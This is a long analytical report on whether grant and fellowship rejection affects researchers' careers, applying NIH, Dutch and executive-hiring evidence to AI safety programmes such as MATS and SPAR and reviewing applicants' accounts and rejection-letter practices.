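Errors in matching people to their papers could still distort this check. For anyone without papers from an NIH grant, the study had to rely on the institution named on the grant application, so a near-miss applicant who never won NIH money and moved to another institution could be harder to find. If those people also did less influential work, missing them would make the near-miss group look better than it was.

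The selection account is still hard to reconcile with the advantage found among everyone who kept publishing. Wang and colleagues' account is equally hard to reconcile with the Dutch study and the replication, neither of which found an advantage among all applicants near the line. Different measures may partly explain the disagreement. Traag and colleagues used average citations up to the day they collected the data, rather than hit rates or five-year citation counts, and a few very highly cited papers can greatly change such an average. One eLife reviewer was also puzzled that citation rates in the replication were much lower after the early decision than before it, since researchers normally progress over time.

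Wang and colleagues could also object that, although the replication began with more than 100,000 applications, its setback comparison uses only those of the 1,699 people near the funding line who applied again after exactly five years. Most of the funders had no strict cut-off, so Traag and colleagues had to estimate where the line fell and then take the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it. Panels often discussed applications after the scoring, so they may have picked winners for qualities not reflected in the scores. This is less worrying because the two groups looked nearly identical in age, PhD year, publications and earlier citations.

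A bigger limitation is that the replication followed people only within a single funder. A near-miss applicant who moved to another country, or took the next proposal to a different agency, counted as never having applied again. This could exaggerate the Matthew effect, and it also makes it harder to tell who "returned". Bol and colleagues partly avoided the problem by including ERC grants in their totals.

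The model of all applicants has a different problem, which is that it has to infer quality, which nobody can observe, from citations and review scores alone. The finding that winners apply more often held up under every assumption tested, at every funder except one in British Columbia. The estimate of how funding affects citations did not hold up under all of those assumptions, so that estimate is poor evidence for or against the setback effect.

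Near misses could also pull ahead of narrow winners without selection or improvement. One of the eLife reviewers pointed out that many funders require early-career winners to start a new line of research, which takes time to attract citations. Narrow winners would then fall behind for a few years and catch up later. This fits the replication, where the gap shows up at five years and is gone by ten, but it fits the NIH data badly, because the near misses there kept their lead in years six to ten.

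Selection probably explains some of the advantage and may explain all of it. The removal test makes it harder to believe that selection explains all of the NIH advantage than Traag and colleagues suggest, because strong winners would have to give up on the agency more often than strong near misses. But the advantage appears at one large American funder and one of six others, and it fades when everyone near the line is included, so a benefit from rejection is too uncertain to promise to a rejected applicant. There is much stronger evidence that rejection leads people to stop applying.

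### Returning applicants in AI safety

None of these studies included AI safety programmes, but the same selection problem would affect any data on repeat applicants to them. Suppose a fellowship found that people who got in on their second attempt did better research than those who got in on their first. The rejection might have taught the second-attempt group something, but it's just as possible that only those whose projects had gone well in the meantime applied again.

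To tell whether a setback improves those who persist or only the strongest return, the programme would need to follow everyone it rejected in a given round, including those who never reapplied. It would also need to look beyond its own records, because someone MATS turns down may join SPAR a few months later, and MATS's records wouldn't distinguish them from someone who gave up.

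## Does missing a training fellowship change who stays in research?

An AI safety fellowship resembles a training place more than a million-dollar grant, because many of its applicants have never held a research job. Three studies compare people who won NIH training places with people who applied and were rejected. Two measured who stayed in research, and in both, rejected applicants were more likely to leave, although many stayed. MATS, ARENA and Constellation publish career outcomes only for people they accepted, so applying these findings to AI safety takes some guesswork.

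### Postdoctoral fellowships

The NIH's F32 fellowship supports recent PhD graduates while they work in a senior scientist's laboratory on a project they proposed. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for NIH postdoctoral training grants from 1980 to 2000. They compared applicants on either side of the funding threshold and found that winning led to about one more paper over the next five years, a 20% increase. A simple regression gave the same result.

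An R01, worth roughly $1.7 million, also led to only one additional paper, according to Jacob and Lefgren's *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, by Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), estimates that a two-year fellowship cost about $120,000 in 2018. Training fellowships therefore seem to produce many more additional papers per dollar than large grants.

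But people who leave research stop publishing, so a fellowship could raise the average number of papers by keeping people in research, by making them more productive, or both. For retention alone to produce a 20% increase, the share of people still publishing would have to rise by a fifth, say from 70% to 84%. The number of papers also doesn't measure the quality of the work.

Not every early-career award has even this effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared medical researchers in Russia who won a presidential grant with those who didn't, and found that the winners' papers and citations increased no more than the others' did. Combining the Russian results with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark showed a small benefit, but the author thought this was because the winners already published often and their output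 was already growing.

Heggeness and colleagues looked more directly at who stays in research. They checked whether people who applied for an F32 between 1996 and 2008 went on to apply for or win NIH research grants at least four years later, up to 2015. They excluded some small NIH institutes and the worst-scoring 40% of applications in each round, almost none of which won. That left 9,276 winners and 5,000 people who had missed out. They then matched winners with people who had similar scores but missed out, in eight versions that varied what else had to match, such as the institute, age, sex and type of degree.

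| Four or more years later | Winners | Missed out | Raw gap (points) | Gap after matching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never applied for an NIH research grant | 57.9% | 71.3% | −13.4 | −4.6 to −9.8 |
| Won an NIH research grant | 26.6% | 16.5% | +10.1 | +1.5 to +6.3 |
| Won an R01 or equivalent | 20.4% | 12.2% | +8.2 | +1.0 to +5.1 |

(The paper's table of raw figures labels the first row as people who never *received* a grant. That can't be right, because 26.6% of the winners did receive one, which leaves 73.4% and not 57.9%. The table of matched results labels the measure as never applying.)

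The effect on applying is the most reliable of the three. It was statistically significant in all eight versions, while the effects on winning grants shrank to almost nothing in one of them. Among people who applied, about 63% of the fellowship winners and 57% of the others won at least one grant. If the people who missed out had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about three quarters of the raw gap in grants would have closed. By the same calculation, applying less explained 30% to 50% of the gap at the Dutch research council.

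The study doesn't measure the quality of anyone's research. It also doesn't count what people did after missing the fellowship, but it lists the usual options: a postdoctoral job funded by a mentor's grant, a place on a university's training grant, foundation funding, another application, or a career outside academic research. So the study mostly compares prestigious training with more ordinary training, and people who missed out were still less likely to apply for grants years later.

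It is less certain whether the matched people were really alike. Besides scores, NIH staff weigh the quality of the training institution and how well the project fits their institute's priorities, and about one application in eight got a decision that was out of line with its score. Heggeness and colleagues conclude that a threshold comparison is invalid for this fellowship, and they criticise Jacob and Lefgren for using one.

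But staff discretion is arguably a bigger problem for matching than for a two-stage threshold comparison like the one Wang and colleagues used for R01s. The threshold comparison can cope with some out-of-order decisions as long as beating the cut-off still raises the chance of funding. Matching assumes that two people with the same score and background don't differ in any other way that affects their careers. When staff pass over a well-scored applicant because the laboratory looks weak, they may be acting on such a difference. The F32 study argues that F32 applicants are a very uniform group, which is plausible but hard to test.

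The study also seems to count anyone who *ever* won an F32 as a winner, including people who succeeded on a second attempt. This would remove some of the most persistent applicants from the comparison group and exaggerate the effect of a single rejection. The estimates also depend on the analysis. The team's 2018 working paper, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, gave an effect on later R01s of 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points, while the published version gave 2.6 to 4.6.

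### Doctors who reached the final round

The closest parallel to an AI safety fellowship is the Associate Training Program that the NIH ran during the Vietnam War, which brought young doctors to the NIH campus for two or three years to learn research from scientists there. A place counted as military service when the armed forces were drafting about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year. Many doctors applied who would otherwise have had little interest in research.

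Researchers thought the rejected applicants' index cards no longer existed until the NIH's archivist found boxes of them in 2015. The cards cover men who passed a first screening on paper and came to the campus for interviews. In *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (2019, published in *Research Policy* in 2021), Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness used the cards to compare 1,929 doctors who attended the programme with 1,146 who didn't, all of whom applied between 1965 and 1975. They traced each doctor's career through sources such as medical licences, CVs and LinkedIn, and lost track of only 13.

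| | Attended | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in academic medicine | 76% | 57% |
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% |
| Published at least one paper after training | 90% | 74% |
| Average papers over a career | 77.7 | 37.2 |
| Average citations over a career | 5,130 | 1,984 |

These raw gaps overstate what the programme did, because the NIH had picked people with better records. About 55% of those who attended had published nothing around the time they applied, compared with 67% of the others. (The paper prints these two figures the wrong way round. Only when swapped do they average out to the 59% it gives for everyone.)

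To adjust for this, the authors estimated each applicant's chance of selection, *p*, from facts such as their medical school and early publications. They then weighted people by how surprising their result was:

weight if attended = 1 ÷ p

weight if not = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

A man who had an 80% chance of selection but missed out counts five times, because he stands in for the many similar men who got in. A man with the same chance who got in counts 1.25 times.

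After this adjustment, attendees still wrote about 68% more papers over their careers, down from 93% before it. The number of highly cited papers rose by a similar proportion, or slightly more. So the programme led to many more good papers, but mostly because attendees wrote more papers of every kind, and the typical paper was probably only a little better. Some of the extra output came from more of them staying in research. If only people in research jobs wrote papers, the difference in first jobs alone would have given attendees 50% more papers.

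Azoulay and colleagues say in a revised summary that attending made doctors "twice as likely" to begin their careers in a research job, and that far fewer of them later gave up research for full-time patient care. The raw shares differ by a factor of only 1.5, so "twice as likely" probably means that the programme doubled the odds. Doubling the odds from a base of 46% gives 63%, an increase of about 17 percentage points.

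The biggest doubt is that interviewers may have seen promise that the index cards don't record, which the weighting can't correct for. The draft lottery could have provided a natural experiment if men whose numbers came up had been more likely to attend, but they weren't. Some choices do seem to have been nearly arbitrary. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he had got his place largely because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet.

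Very few of the rejected applicants went to war, and only one applicant in the sample appears to have served in Vietnam. Some did their service at the Center for Disease Control or the Indian Health Service. Many trained in research at ordinary academic hospitals, and nearly half of the whole group went on to a research job.

### Why alumni can't speak for the people who missed out

Anthony Fauci, who attended the programme and later ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, said in 1998 that without it he would probably have been practising medicine in Manhattan. Another alumnus, Harry Keiser, said he would almost certainly have gone into private practice. Both may well have been right about themselves, but 46% of those who missed out on the programme still became researchers. A study that relied on alumni like Fauci and Keiser would have put that share near zero.

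AI safety programmes face the same problem when they ask former fellows what they would have done otherwise. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, but according to the anonymous analysis of its selection process, the survey was opt-in and attracted the more engaged and successful alumni. Suppose 40 out of 100 alumni answer such a survey, and 30 of those 40 say they would not be in the field without the fellowship. That is 75% of the answers, but the share among all 100 could be from 30% to 90%.

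Even if everyone answered, they would be guessing what they would have done without the fellowship. Someone who got into MATS at the first attempt doesn't know whether SPAR would have taken them three months later. Alumni also can't speak for the person who would otherwise have had their place. And their answers describe the average fellow, while the effect of a near miss depends on the last few people admitted and the first few turned away. Those people may have had fewer other options than the strongest fellows.

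The selection analysis at MATS uses applications, reviews, mentors' evaluations, alumni publications and the alumni survey. None of these sources follows rejected applicants who never reapplied, so they can't show how rejection affects the careers of AI safety applicants. The analysis recommends tracking returning applicants by their earlier results, but that would still leave out people who don't reapply.

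Finding out seems feasible, since the study of the doctors traced nearly everyone decades later, mostly from public sources. A programme could start by comparing everyone who got an offer with everyone on the waiting list. With the roughly 120 offers and 63 waiting-list places in MATS's summer 2026 cohort, the difference in the share working in AI safety a year later would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Four or five cohorts of that size would give a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect.

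This comparison would somewhat favour the fellowship, because streams made offers to the people they liked best. The bias might be modest. In three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. (Only people who got in have ratings, which makes applications look less informative than they are.)

### How a three-month fellowship differs

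The doctors spent two or three years at the NIH, while a MATS fellowship lasts ten to twelve weeks and ARENA's course lasts five. People can't learn as much in that time, so missing a short programme should do less harm. It may still matter if the programme gives people a way into the field. In MATS's analysis, references from people at AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other types of reference, and a fellowship is an obvious way to get one. Azoulay and colleagues also describe early research careers as brittle, meaning that small setbacks can push people out.

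Rejected AI safety applicants can soon try again, because there are many programmes and they run often. This probably softens the effect of any one rejection, but the F32 results are a reason not to assume that the effect disappears, since F32 applicants could also reapply or train elsewhere.

People can also work on AI safety without a formal position more easily than they can do medical research without a laboratory. A software engineer rejected by MATS can run experiments on openly available models and publish the results. But people can keep up unpaid work only while they have savings or free evenings, and such work makes it harder to measure who has left the field. An NIH grant application is a crude sign that a biomedical scientist is still active, but AI safety has no equivalent that covers independent researchers, company staff and government officials.

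The reasons for applying also differ. The draft led doctors who were undecided about research to apply, and a training programme can change the careers of undecided people more than those of people who have already decided. Many AI safety applicants are already committed, like the six ARENA participants who had job offers before their course began.

Missing one fellowship may make almost no difference to a committed applicant who finds another programme within a few months. It is likely to matter most for people who are still deciding whether to enter the field and have no contacts or income in it. These people are also the hardest to trace after a rejection.

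## How do repeated rejections discourage applicants, and whom do they drive out?

One rejection may matter little to someone who soon finds another fellowship, but many people who try to enter AI safety collect ten or twenty. Some have written about lost weeks, dwindling savings and losing faith in a community they had planned their careers around. Their accounts help explain why people leave but don't show how many do, because those who leave quietly seldom write about it. The best measurements of who gives up come from other fields. In a study of British executives, for example, rejection discouraged women from trying again more than it discouraged men.

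Most accounts come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. It overlaps heavily with AI safety, and many people apply for jobs in both. The older accounts are mostly about jobs with a single opening, so they don't carry over exactly to fellowships that take dozens of people.

### What applicants went through

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) is the best-known account. Its pseudonymous author had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. In 12 months the author applied for 20 positions, mostly in research, grantmaking and operations, and got no offers. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, a total the author guesses would double if it included finding positions and looking into visas. Only four of the 20 employers and funders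 paid for any of this time.

The post lists the hours for each application, which add up as follows:

| How the application ended | Positions | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| No offer after what seemed to be the final round | 5 | 99 |
| Rejected for a grant with only one round | 1 | 40 |
| Rejected at another stage | 9 | 123 |
| No reply, or the employer hired nobody | 2 | 11 |
| The author dropped out | 3 | 25 |
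| Total | 20 | 298 |

Four applications took up more than half of the hours. The longest took 50 hours and was for a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which rejected the author after a second work test (a sample task that an employer sets for applicants). Someone who commented on the post spent about 30 hours applying to the same programme and was accepted.

Reaching the later rounds didn't discourage the author at first, and was one reason they kept applying. They eventually moved on to other work connected with effective altruism, so even this account isn't about someone who left.

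A later account, *On failing to get EA jobs* (April 2024), is more directly about AI safety. Its author, an applicant using the name Ávila, reported 18 rejections, 12 of them from effective altruism organisations. They included several from AI safety fellowships and one from an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which had told applicants it could take only 20 of 600. Most of the rejections came in the first round, which surprised Ávila because most of the programmes were for people early in their careers. In April the search looked like a complete failure, but by June Ávila had received three acceptances, along with about nine more rejections.

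The applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS's winter 2026 round didn't get a place there. They spent about 61 hours on seven programmes and received offers from SPAR, Astra and ERA, another research fellowship. They nearly missed the SPAR offer because an email said that every project had turned them down. Two mentors who had held interviews were surprised to hear this and got in touch, and it turned out there had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked. Someone whose mentors hadn't followed up would probably have believed the email.

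Others still had no offer when they wrote. One had submitted 15 applications, done seven interviews and 14 hours of work tests, and received no feedback. This person was starting to think they might never get a job in effective altruism or AI risk.

### Why these rejections hurt more than others

In *The Cost of Rejection* (2021), Daystar Eld, a therapist who works with people in effective altruism, argues that rejection hurts more when it comes from people the applicant admires and wants to join, and when there are only a handful of possible employers rather than a hundred. Other careers also involve plenty of rejection, but few applicants to them are told that the work may save the world. Eld says that a number of people have burnt out or felt unable to stay in the community because they felt inadequate.

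A therapist mostly meets people who are struggling, so Eld's clients can't show how common this is. But as one commenter pointed out, therapists hear things that people would never tell an employer. Hiring managers may therefore underestimate the problem.

The small number of employers also makes it risky to specialise. A commenter on Eld's post describes an imaginary applicant, Sally, who goes to graduate school to prepare for a particular kind of work. She then finds that only three or four organisations do it and only two are hiring. Neither replies to her application. The commenter based Sally on real cases, though not exactly on any one. A software engineer rejected by one company can apply to many others, but Sally's degree may be of little use elsewhere. In AI safety, the same difference probably exists between machine learning engineers and people trained for a narrow area of policy.

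When employers want similar things, an applicant rejected by one is usually more likely to be rejected by the others. Someone with an independent 5% chance at each of 20 organisations would have about a 36% chance of getting no offers (0.95²⁰). If all 20 want the same credential or contacts, an applicant who lacks them could be rejected everywhere, and the last ten applications would add very little to the chance of success.

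Sometimes one organisation's decision draws directly on another's evaluation. In 2018, the funder Open Philanthropy reused one applicant's test from the charity evaluator GiveWell, and CHAI passed interview notes to another organisation. This saved time and led to new openings, and the organisations had asked permission to refer the applicant. But Ávila would rather employers didn't share work tests or evaluations, because one bad result could affect every later application.

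Many applicants had expected to be in demand. The applicant who wrote the 2019 post had read career advice, been to conferences and talked to dozens of people, and concluded that organisations were desperate for staff and would be easy to join. After the rejections, the message seemed to be "we meant capable people. Not you." The applicant stresses that nobody said this.

The author didn't think most of these effective altruism jobs were clearly better than working in biosecurity or taking a master's degree in machine learning. But they were the jobs the author heard about by email, and getting one would have felt like having succeeded. The author says they would have looked for alternatives sooner if they had known the odds. Applicants to MATS can now at least look up its acceptance rate.

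For some people the damage went beyond their careers. A recent graduate of a leading university, replying to the 2019 post, described more than 20 failed applications in seven months. Effective altruism had been the biggest thing in the graduate's life as a student, and other members had fully expected the graduate to work for one of its organisations. The rejections worsened the graduate's depression and anxiety, and they gradually stopped identifying with the movement, "no doubt as a self-defence mechanism".

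Applicants who don't know why they were rejected find it harder to decide what to do next. *Thank You For Your Time* (2024), an independent study of job seekers in effective altruism, surveyed 91 people in 2023 and interviewed 19. Many interviewees said the lack of useful feedback was their biggest obstacle. They couldn't tell whether the same weakness had caused every rejection or each had a different cause.

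Rejected AI safety applicants may also worry about running out of time. A forum post from September 2025, written for people who had been rejected from every job they applied for, suggests spending five years building skills elsewhere and then coming back. But some applicants expect AI to match people at most kinds of work within three to five years, so they may think that following this advice would mean returning too late. In response to this worry, the post says that such early dates are far from certain. This is reasonable, but it may not comfort someone who chose the field because they think those dates are likely.

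### Who can't afford to keep trying

Repeated applications are easier for people with money. One commenter on the 2019 post spent at least 101 hours on applications in 2018, plus a week at a conference in San Francisco. The trip cost between $1,000 and $5,000, or 10% to 50% of the commenter's available savings. They could afford it only because they had started with more than $10,000 and could always move back in with their parents. The commenter did get a place, but their impression, which was not based on a count, was that the system was losing more people in less comfortable positions.

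One person interviewed for *Thank You For Your Time* had no reliable computer or internet connection at home and could apply only from work, on an employer's equipment. Several interviewees had used up their savings during the search. Some couldn't take time away from work or family for the later stages, so they had to drop out before anyone rejected them.

The survey itself gives a different impression of what stood in people's way:

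| Barrier | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Needing to switch fields | 19 |
| Low confidence, impostor syndrome and similar problems | 15 |
| Competition for roles | 13 |
| Age | 11 |
| Immigration problems, or perceived discrimination by country or region | 11 |
| Unreasonable demands during hiring | 10 |
| No professional network | 7 |
| Too little time for the search | 5 |
| Salary needs | 4 |

Time and salary rank lowest, despite the complaints about unpaid hours. This may be partly because people with no time to look for a job were less likely to join the online groups where the survey was advertised or to fill it in. Some who complained about unreasonable demands may also have meant long work tests.

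The usual advice after many rejections is to gain experience elsewhere, or to take a well-paid job and donate part of the salary. This advice is less useful to mid-career applicants, who made up about a quarter of the survey's respondents. They already have outside experience, and someone who has raised funds for charities for 14 years can't easily move into a highly paid corporate job. A professional with more than nine years' experience replied to the September 2025 post that the advice fits people in their early twenties much better.

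The same person suspected that organisations prefer people who have been part of effective altruism since university, but acknowledged that this was based on casual observation. If they are right, several more years of outside work might not improve a mid-career applicant's chances.

Long selection processes can also put experienced people off before they apply. In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*, an online question-and-answer session, a professional with 15 years' experience said that a seven-hour work test had greatly reduced their motivation to go for a job they were excited about, even though the employer was offering to pay for the test.

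### The case that this is normal, or even healthy

Some people in effective altruism see a large pool of strong rejected applicants as a good sign. One argument on the movement's forum is that even an unsuccessful application does some good, because it makes the organisation more likely to find an excellent person. The manager of Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment round said that applicants shouldn't worry about wasting the organisation's time, since it could always cut more people at each stage.

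This is true from the employer's side, but it leaves out the applicants' time. If 100 people each spend 20 hours applying for one job, they use 2,000 hours in total, or about a year of full-time work. To justify that time, the person hired has to be much better than the one the employer would have found in a smaller pool. That may well be the case for very important jobs, but it is harder to believe of every junior position. The same Open Philanthropy manager concluded that the organisation's ability to use the available talent was "weak".

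A stronger argument is that most useful work is outside these organisations. One forum commenter guessed that more than 95% of highly impactful jobs are elsewhere, because the movement's organisations employ so few people. In AI safety, one person who advises decision-makers at large technology organisations reported applying to every advertised fellowship and scholarship for at least five years without being accepted. Yet politicians had cited this person's work in parliament twice in the previous year.

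On this view, someone who stops applying for fellowships may not be a loss, just as a scientist who disappears from the NIH's records may still be doing medical research. But this depends on where the person goes. Another commenter knew someone who now worked for one of the largest technology companies after effective altruism organisations had all rejected them. That could be a loss to AI safety or a step towards contributing later, and the commenter didn't say which.

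Others point out that competition in AI safety is no harsher than in other careers people badly want. Scientists looking for professorships may send more than 50 applications and spend over 100 hours on them, and actors and musicians face worse. The comparison gives applicants a good reason not to take rejection personally, but it defends the system less well, because academia and the arts also lose capable people through repeated rejection.

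People also disagreed about whether the job shortage was getting worse. A commenter on *The Cost of Rejection* estimated that jobs and committed members had both grown by about 20% a year since 2015, and guessed that jobs had recently grown faster. Eld replied that the number of people without such jobs would still rise. If there are 1,000 members and 200 jobs, for example, 20% growth in both raises the number without a job from 800 to 960, even though the proportion with a job stays the same.

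### The stories nobody posts

These accounts are a skewed sample, because people who leave quietly have little reason to write a forum post for the community they have left. Many of those who do write have since succeeded, which makes persistence look more reliable than it is. For instance, *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (Hobbhahn, 2023) looks back on applying to AI safety organisations in 2022. By the time Hobbhahn published it, he had run several hiring rounds for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. His advice may be good, but his path isn't typical of rejected applicants.

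There is also a bias in the other direction, because people in the middle of a bad search are more likely to post than people who found a place on their third attempt. Ávila, for example, chose to write while still waiting for answers, expecting to lose the motivation after getting a job. Readers therefore see too many miserable searches and happy endings, and too few accounts from people who gave up and did something else.

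In the *Thank You For Your Time* survey, 75 of the 84 people who described their feelings about their job search (89%) expressed negative ones such as stress or hopelessness. But they were all looking for work, which is unpleasant in most fields, and there was no comparison group. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so it doesn't show who later gave up.

Fear of rejection can make people give up before anyone has turned them down, so they don't appear in any count of rejected applicants. A woman who now hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, once dropped out of an Open Philanthropy hiring round because she was so afraid of rejection. She has told the story because her career went well, and others who dropped out for the same reason probably haven't told theirs.

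### Who tries again after a rejection?

Rejection may drive out some groups more than others. In *Leaning Out*, Brands and Fernandez-Mateo (2017) found from an executive search firm's records that women were less likely than men to consider another job with an employer that had rejected them.

*How to stop women leaning out*, an article from London Business School, where both researchers worked, describes research on 10,000 senior executives competing for top jobs in the UK. Rejection made both men and women less willing to try again, but the effect was more than 1.5 times as strong for women.

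A difference like this can build up with each rejection. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for senior jobs, and each rejection makes 10% of the remaining men and 15% of the remaining women stop applying. After five rejections, 59 men and 44 women are left, so women's share of the pool has fallen from 50% to 43%, even if employers treated both groups identically.

The researchers also ran a survey and an experiment with executives to find out why. Lack of confidence and dislike of risk didn't explain the difference. The researchers argue that because women are a minority in senior management, a rejection is more likely to make them wonder whether they belong there. This doubt makes women care more about fair treatment and more likely to see their own treatment as unfair. These women then conclude that the organisation wouldn't value them and don't apply there again.

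London Business School warns that encouraging more women to apply could backfire if the organisation mainly ends up rejecting more of them. *Leaning Out*, the Institute for Gender and the Economy's summary of the same research, puts much of the responsibility on employers, whose recruitment may fail to signal that women are welcome.

The finding may not fully apply to AI safety. Executives usually have a job already and can choose among many firms, while a fellowship applicant may have neither advantage. The study also measured willingness to apply to the same employer again, not departure from the profession. But refusing to reapply matters more in a small field, because a person who won't apply to MATS again has given up one of the main ways into AI safety research.

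Newer research looks at IT and computer programming, which are closer to technical AI safety work. Yang told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that rejection can discourage people enough to change how they look for jobs, and that this matters for gender inequality. Yang expects the study's results to apply to any male-dominated field. That would include AI safety wherever men are a large majority, but the study did not test this prediction there.

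Evidence from science funding is harder to interpret. *Gender differences in peer reviewed grant applications, awards, and amounts*, a 2023 review that combined results from many studies, found that women accounted for 31% of resubmitted grant applications. The figure came from ten sources covering 44,138 resubmissions, and the share ranged from 23% to 62%. It doesn't show that women try again less often than men, because 31% of the people eligible to resubmit may have been women. The figure also mixes people whose earlier applications had failed with people who had already won grants.

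Race may also affect who gives up, but the available comparison covers only people who applied again. *Downstream funding success of early career researchers for resubmitted versus new applications* (Doyle, Baiocchi and Kiernan, 2021) studied medical school researchers whose first R01 application to the NIH had failed. It compared those who revised and resubmitted the application with those who submitted a new one, and examined whether resubmitting made more difference for researchers from under-represented minorities. This can help someone choose between resubmitting and writing a new application.

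It isn't clear whether anyone has counted AI safety reapplicants by sex, race, nationality or income. *Thank You For Your Time* collected no demographic information, in the hope that people would be more comfortable answering, but its author later called this a mistake. The applicants' accounts don't provide this information either, because most of the writers left out personal details to protect their job prospects. Ávila deleted a whole section about their own background, worried that employers might recognise them.

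## What do programmes tell rejected applicants, and does feedback help?

AI safety programmes tell almost everyone they reject to apply again, but few applicants learn why they were rejected or how close they came. Organisations have some good reasons for withholding this information, though most of these are weaker for applicants who reached the later stages. It is harder to say whether more feedback would help. In hiring studies, explanations made selection seem fairer, and in business competitions, bad news led some founders to give up. It isn't clear whether anyone has run a similar test on rejected AI safety applicants.

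### What the letters contain

The most useful comparison of rejection letters is a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author, who runs a fellowship at the Lisbon AI Safety Hub, collected rejection letters that they and their colleagues had received, asked some organisations for theirs, and added more in September 2026. The collection eventually covered 26 organisations, including MATS, SPAR, Constellation, BlueDot and GovAI, which trains researchers in AI governance. The author used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to look for common features.

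Almost every organisation advised rejected applicants to apply again. BlueDot was recommended in nearly half the letters, and 80,000 Hours was also recommended frequently. Many organisations encouraged applicants to share work publicly, for example by blogging, publishing code or posting research on a forum.

An introductory BlueDot course may suit someone who has read little about AI safety. But a person who has taken all of BlueDot's courses and then passed two rounds at MATS learns nothing from being told to take one, and may feel, in the comparison's phrase, stuck at the starting gate. Similarly, when everyone is told to apply again, nobody can tell from that advice whether their own chances are good.

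A few organisations sent only a generic note of a few sentences, with almost no feedback or resources. The author doesn't name them.

The comparison uses a convenience sample, so it shows what some programmes do but not how common each practice is. The letters came from people the author knew or people who chose to send them in, and an organisation that is proud of its letters has more reason to share them. The author didn't publish the letters or a count of their features, which makes Claude's analysis hard to check. One letter can also give a misleading picture of a programme that sends several. SPAR has a separate letter for the top 10% of the people it rejects, but the author received it only after the first version of the post. Some of the programmes that seemed to say almost nothing may have better letters for applicants who got further.

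The post also doesn't measure what happened to the people who received the letters. It praises several organisations for their effort, which seems fair, but nobody has shown that their applicants were more likely to improve or stay in the field.

### Different letters for different people

Constellation explains what it looks for and what made past applicants stand out, and gives separate advice for different stages and tracks. The person who wrote most of its letter replied to the post to ask for suggestions. MARS, a mentored research programme, sends a second message about a month later with more information and encouragement. The delay might help people take in the advice because their disappointment has had time to fade, but that is a guess.

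ML4Good, which runs introductory training, has seven versions of its rejection letter, which share a structure but differ in detail depending on why the person wasn't accepted. It invites overqualified applicants to apply as teachers, directs people in the wrong track to a better one, and puts near misses on a waiting list. Other versions are for people who are too young or at the wrong point in their careers. The system takes a lot of work to set up, but then reviewers mostly just pick the right version.

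Lateral Workshop, another introductory programme, keeps one letter for its top rejected applicants and tells them plainly that they were among the best.

The most detailed feedback in the collection came from MATS, which varies its letters by stage. One of the author's colleagues, who had reached the third stage, got long comments on their work test and a list of resources for their project, much of it written by language models. Machine-written comments make it practical to respond to hundreds of people, but they may not contain the real reason for a rejection. If a mentor turned someone down because another applicant knew the mentor's codebase, a model given only the work test will still produce criticisms of it, and the applicant may spend months correcting something that didn't affect the decision.

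This is less of a danger at MATS's earlier stages, where a language model scored the applications. MATS could tell applicants whether research skills, technical execution or soft skills lowered their score the most, and that would at least be a true account of the decision.

### Advice on a website, and two templates

SPAR publishes some of its advice for rejected applicants. It tells them that a rejection isn't a judgment on their potential or their chances in later rounds. Different mentors take part each time, so someone who reapplies is considered afresh. SPAR also acknowledges that a rejection sometimes means the applicant needs more skills before reapplying. It suggests that technical applicants work through ARENA's course materials or try to reproduce a paper's results, and that policy applicants build up writing samples.

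All of this is sensible, and SPAR doesn't have to do any extra work for each new reader. But applicants can't learn from a public page whether they were unlucky or unprepared, and most will be tempted to pick the explanation they prefer. SPAR's letter for the top 10% solves this problem for the people who get it.

The person who wrote the comparison thinks programmes need at least two different rejection letters, one for near misses and one for people who need a lot more training, and published templates for both in September 2026. The templates were written with Claude's help, and any programme can copy them.

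The near-miss template tells applicants that they were among the strongest in the round. It lists what the programme weighs most heavily, then invites them to a hackathon and asks them to apply for the next cohort. Its weak point is that it says they stood out on "some of these" qualities without saying which. A programme that copies the template could fix this by naming one or two.

The other template has a bigger problem. It is meant for people who are far from ready, but it doesn't make that clear, even though knowing it would help them decide what to do. It opens by saying that there were many more strong applicants than places, asks them not to read too much into the decision, and encourages them to apply again if they will be in Lisbon. The letter is kind and suggests where to start learning, but a reader could easily conclude that they had only just missed out.

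### Why organisations keep their reasons to themselves

The most common explanation is time. The Future Fund, a grantmaker that was active in 2022, rejected more than 1,600 applications in a single open call, and its staff said that detailed feedback for all of them would have cut significantly into their work for the year. MATS made no offer to 2,077 of the people who applied for its summer 2026 cohort. If staff spent 15 minutes on each person, an invented but modest figure, the cost would depend heavily on whom they included:

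| Who gets individual comments | People | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone without an offer | 2,077 | 519 hours |
| Only people invited to a work test or interview, or put on the waiting list | 393 | 98 hours |
| Only the waiting list | 63 | 16 hours |

The first row comes to about 13 weeks of full-time work, and the last to two days. So lack of time is a strong reason not to give everyone detailed feedback, but a weak reason not to give it to near misses.

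Some organisations already give more feedback to applicants who get further. In *Benefits of being rejected from CEA's Online team*, a former hiring manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and the movement's forum, says he gave people rejected at the first stages a category, such as "not enough relevant experience". Those who did a work trial got one or two paragraphs about it, and those who reached the final stage got about a page. This also seems fair, since the people who put in the most hours get the most feedback.

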